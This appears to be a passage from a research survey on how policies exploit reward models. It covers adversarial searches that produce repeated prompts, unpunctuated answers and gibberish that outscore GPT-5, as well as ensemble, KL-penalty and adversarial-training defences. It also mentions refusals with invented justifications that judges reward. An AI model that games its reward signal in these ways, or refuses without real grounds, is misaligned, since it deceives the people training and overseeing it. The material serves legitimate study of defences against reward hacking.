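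In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for errors that reward models do not share. They trained a policy to produce answers that a target reward model scored above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scored as low as possible. The method resembles Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers, which fools one network while ten others stay correct.

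Researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its answer higher than the ordinary one and people judged it worse. Success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

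These look like bugs, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the other reward models. The method partly explains this result. For two of the three targets, the second reward model in the search was another of the targets, so the search had already selected answers that this model scored low. Only transfer to models not used in the search is independent evidence.

Ordinary over-optimisation is a more informative comparison. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target alone for three times the best number of steps, in a setup with a gold reward model. Only 1.3% of its answers on new prompts met a strict test for an error, which required a high target score and a gold score near the bottom of the usual range. The rest were often good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. The search for disagreement met the test on every prompt. So, as with images, a plain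 search seems to find mainly features, while a search that avoids what other models have in common finds bugs easily.

Language-model judges missed some of these errors. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The judge and the reward model come from the same model family, which may be why they make some of the same mistakes.

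Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks for adversarial training. They paired about 1,000 disputed answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary answers "preferred", added the pairs to the training data, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer. The best quality that a policy reached improved little, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%. The procedure took about three times the computation of ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse.

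### Meaningless text with a high score

All the searches described so far produced mostly readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce text that a reward model would score highly, whether or not it made sense. The main reward model they targeted had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

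The search produced fragments of words, code and several languages. These scored +43.78 on average, while answers written by GPT-5 scored +17.48. All 800 outputs scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Before the search began, the same method produced text that scored −18.15, and random tokens scored −3.42. Against a second reward model, built on a different language model, the search reached +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5 and −7.94 for random tokens.

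As Zhang and colleagues argue, the random baseline rules out the trivial explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. But the off-manifold account does not depend on that explanation. If the model's output far from the data is arbitrary, most unfamiliar inputs get unremarkable scores, and a search finds the rare ones that score high. Under the feature account, random tokens should also score low, because they contain few of the patterns that predict preference.

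In the linear model from the lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, the effects of search and noise differ in the same way whether the weights follow a real pattern in the data or are left over from random initialisation. A random baseline therefore shows that the search was necessary, but not whether it found a non-robust feature or an off-manifold bug.

Zhang and colleagues attacked two reward models, so they could have run a transfer test by scoring the text made for one model with the other, but they report no such test. If the text scored no better than random tokens on the second model, it would probably be a bug of the first. They also report no relabelling test, which would train a new reward model on the text. If that model learned ordinary preferences, this would be the first strong evidence from text for the feature account.

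One observation hints at a bug. In a variant of the attack whose outputs averaged +33.64, versions shortened to 1,792 tokens or fewer scored below the GPT-5 average. The score jumped from about +7 to above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens. If the text were accumulating patterns that predict quality, the score would probably rise more gradually. However, the search rewarded only complete outputs, so the decisive part may have come at the end.

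### What each account implies for defences

The table sorts the failures by the two properties that best separate the accounts.

| Failure | Do other judges share it? | Does it predict preference in ordinary data? | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summaries, more copying | Yes | Slightly | Feature, exaggerated by search |
| Answers formatted as lists | Mostly | Not on its own | Shared extrapolation, or a feature on some prompts |
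| Refusals with invented justifications | Yes, including GPT-4.1 | Not measured | Probably a feature |
| Answers that a second reward model disputes | Weakly or not at all | Not measured | Bug of one model |
| Meaningless text | Not tested | Not measured | Undecided, probably a bug |

Ensembles reduce errors specific to a single model, as the off-manifold account predicts, but do little about errors their members share. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to the gold score on ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.05, but had a correlation of −0.70 on their adversarial answers. Large disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but penalizing every small disagreement mostly adds noise. Ensemble members with different pretraining are worth the extra compute, and members trained on different people's judgments might help more,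 because they would be less likely to inherit the same biases.

A KL penalty should also work best against bugs. If the starting model writes lists in 8% of its answers, raising this to 50% without changing anything else adds about 0.6 nats of KL divergence, less than best-of-16 selection does. A policy that reliably writes 2,048 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the starting model, adds roughly 14,000 nats. Even a weak penalty would discourage the gibberish, while one strong enough to prevent the increase in lists would also prevent most useful changes. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their result doesn't show that one would fail.

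This may explain why the penalty has helped little in practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same divergence, but the policy trained with it had a higher proxy score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues also saw no benefit from the penalty. If the policies in these experiments were exploiting changes to fluent text that barely increased divergence, a penalty on divergence would have done little to stop them.

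Adversarial training can in principle correct both kinds of error, but it needs correct labels. For small changes to images, the original photograph supplies the label. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this no longer works once an attacker is allowed to change anything, and that asking people to label every case is slow and lets their errors into the training. Bukharin and colleagues instead treated a very low score from a second reward model as a sign of a bad answer. That works for bugs, but as they acknowledge, it misses any answer that all the reward models wrongly score highly.

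Correcting shared errors requires labels from a source without the same bias, such as pairs in which a careful reader has marked the longer or more flattering answer as worse. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good answers and answers that exploit the reward model to estimate "hacking directions" in eight reward models, then edits the models without full retraining. This kind of repair is much better suited to a feature that many answers share than to a bug that depends on one particular string of tokens.
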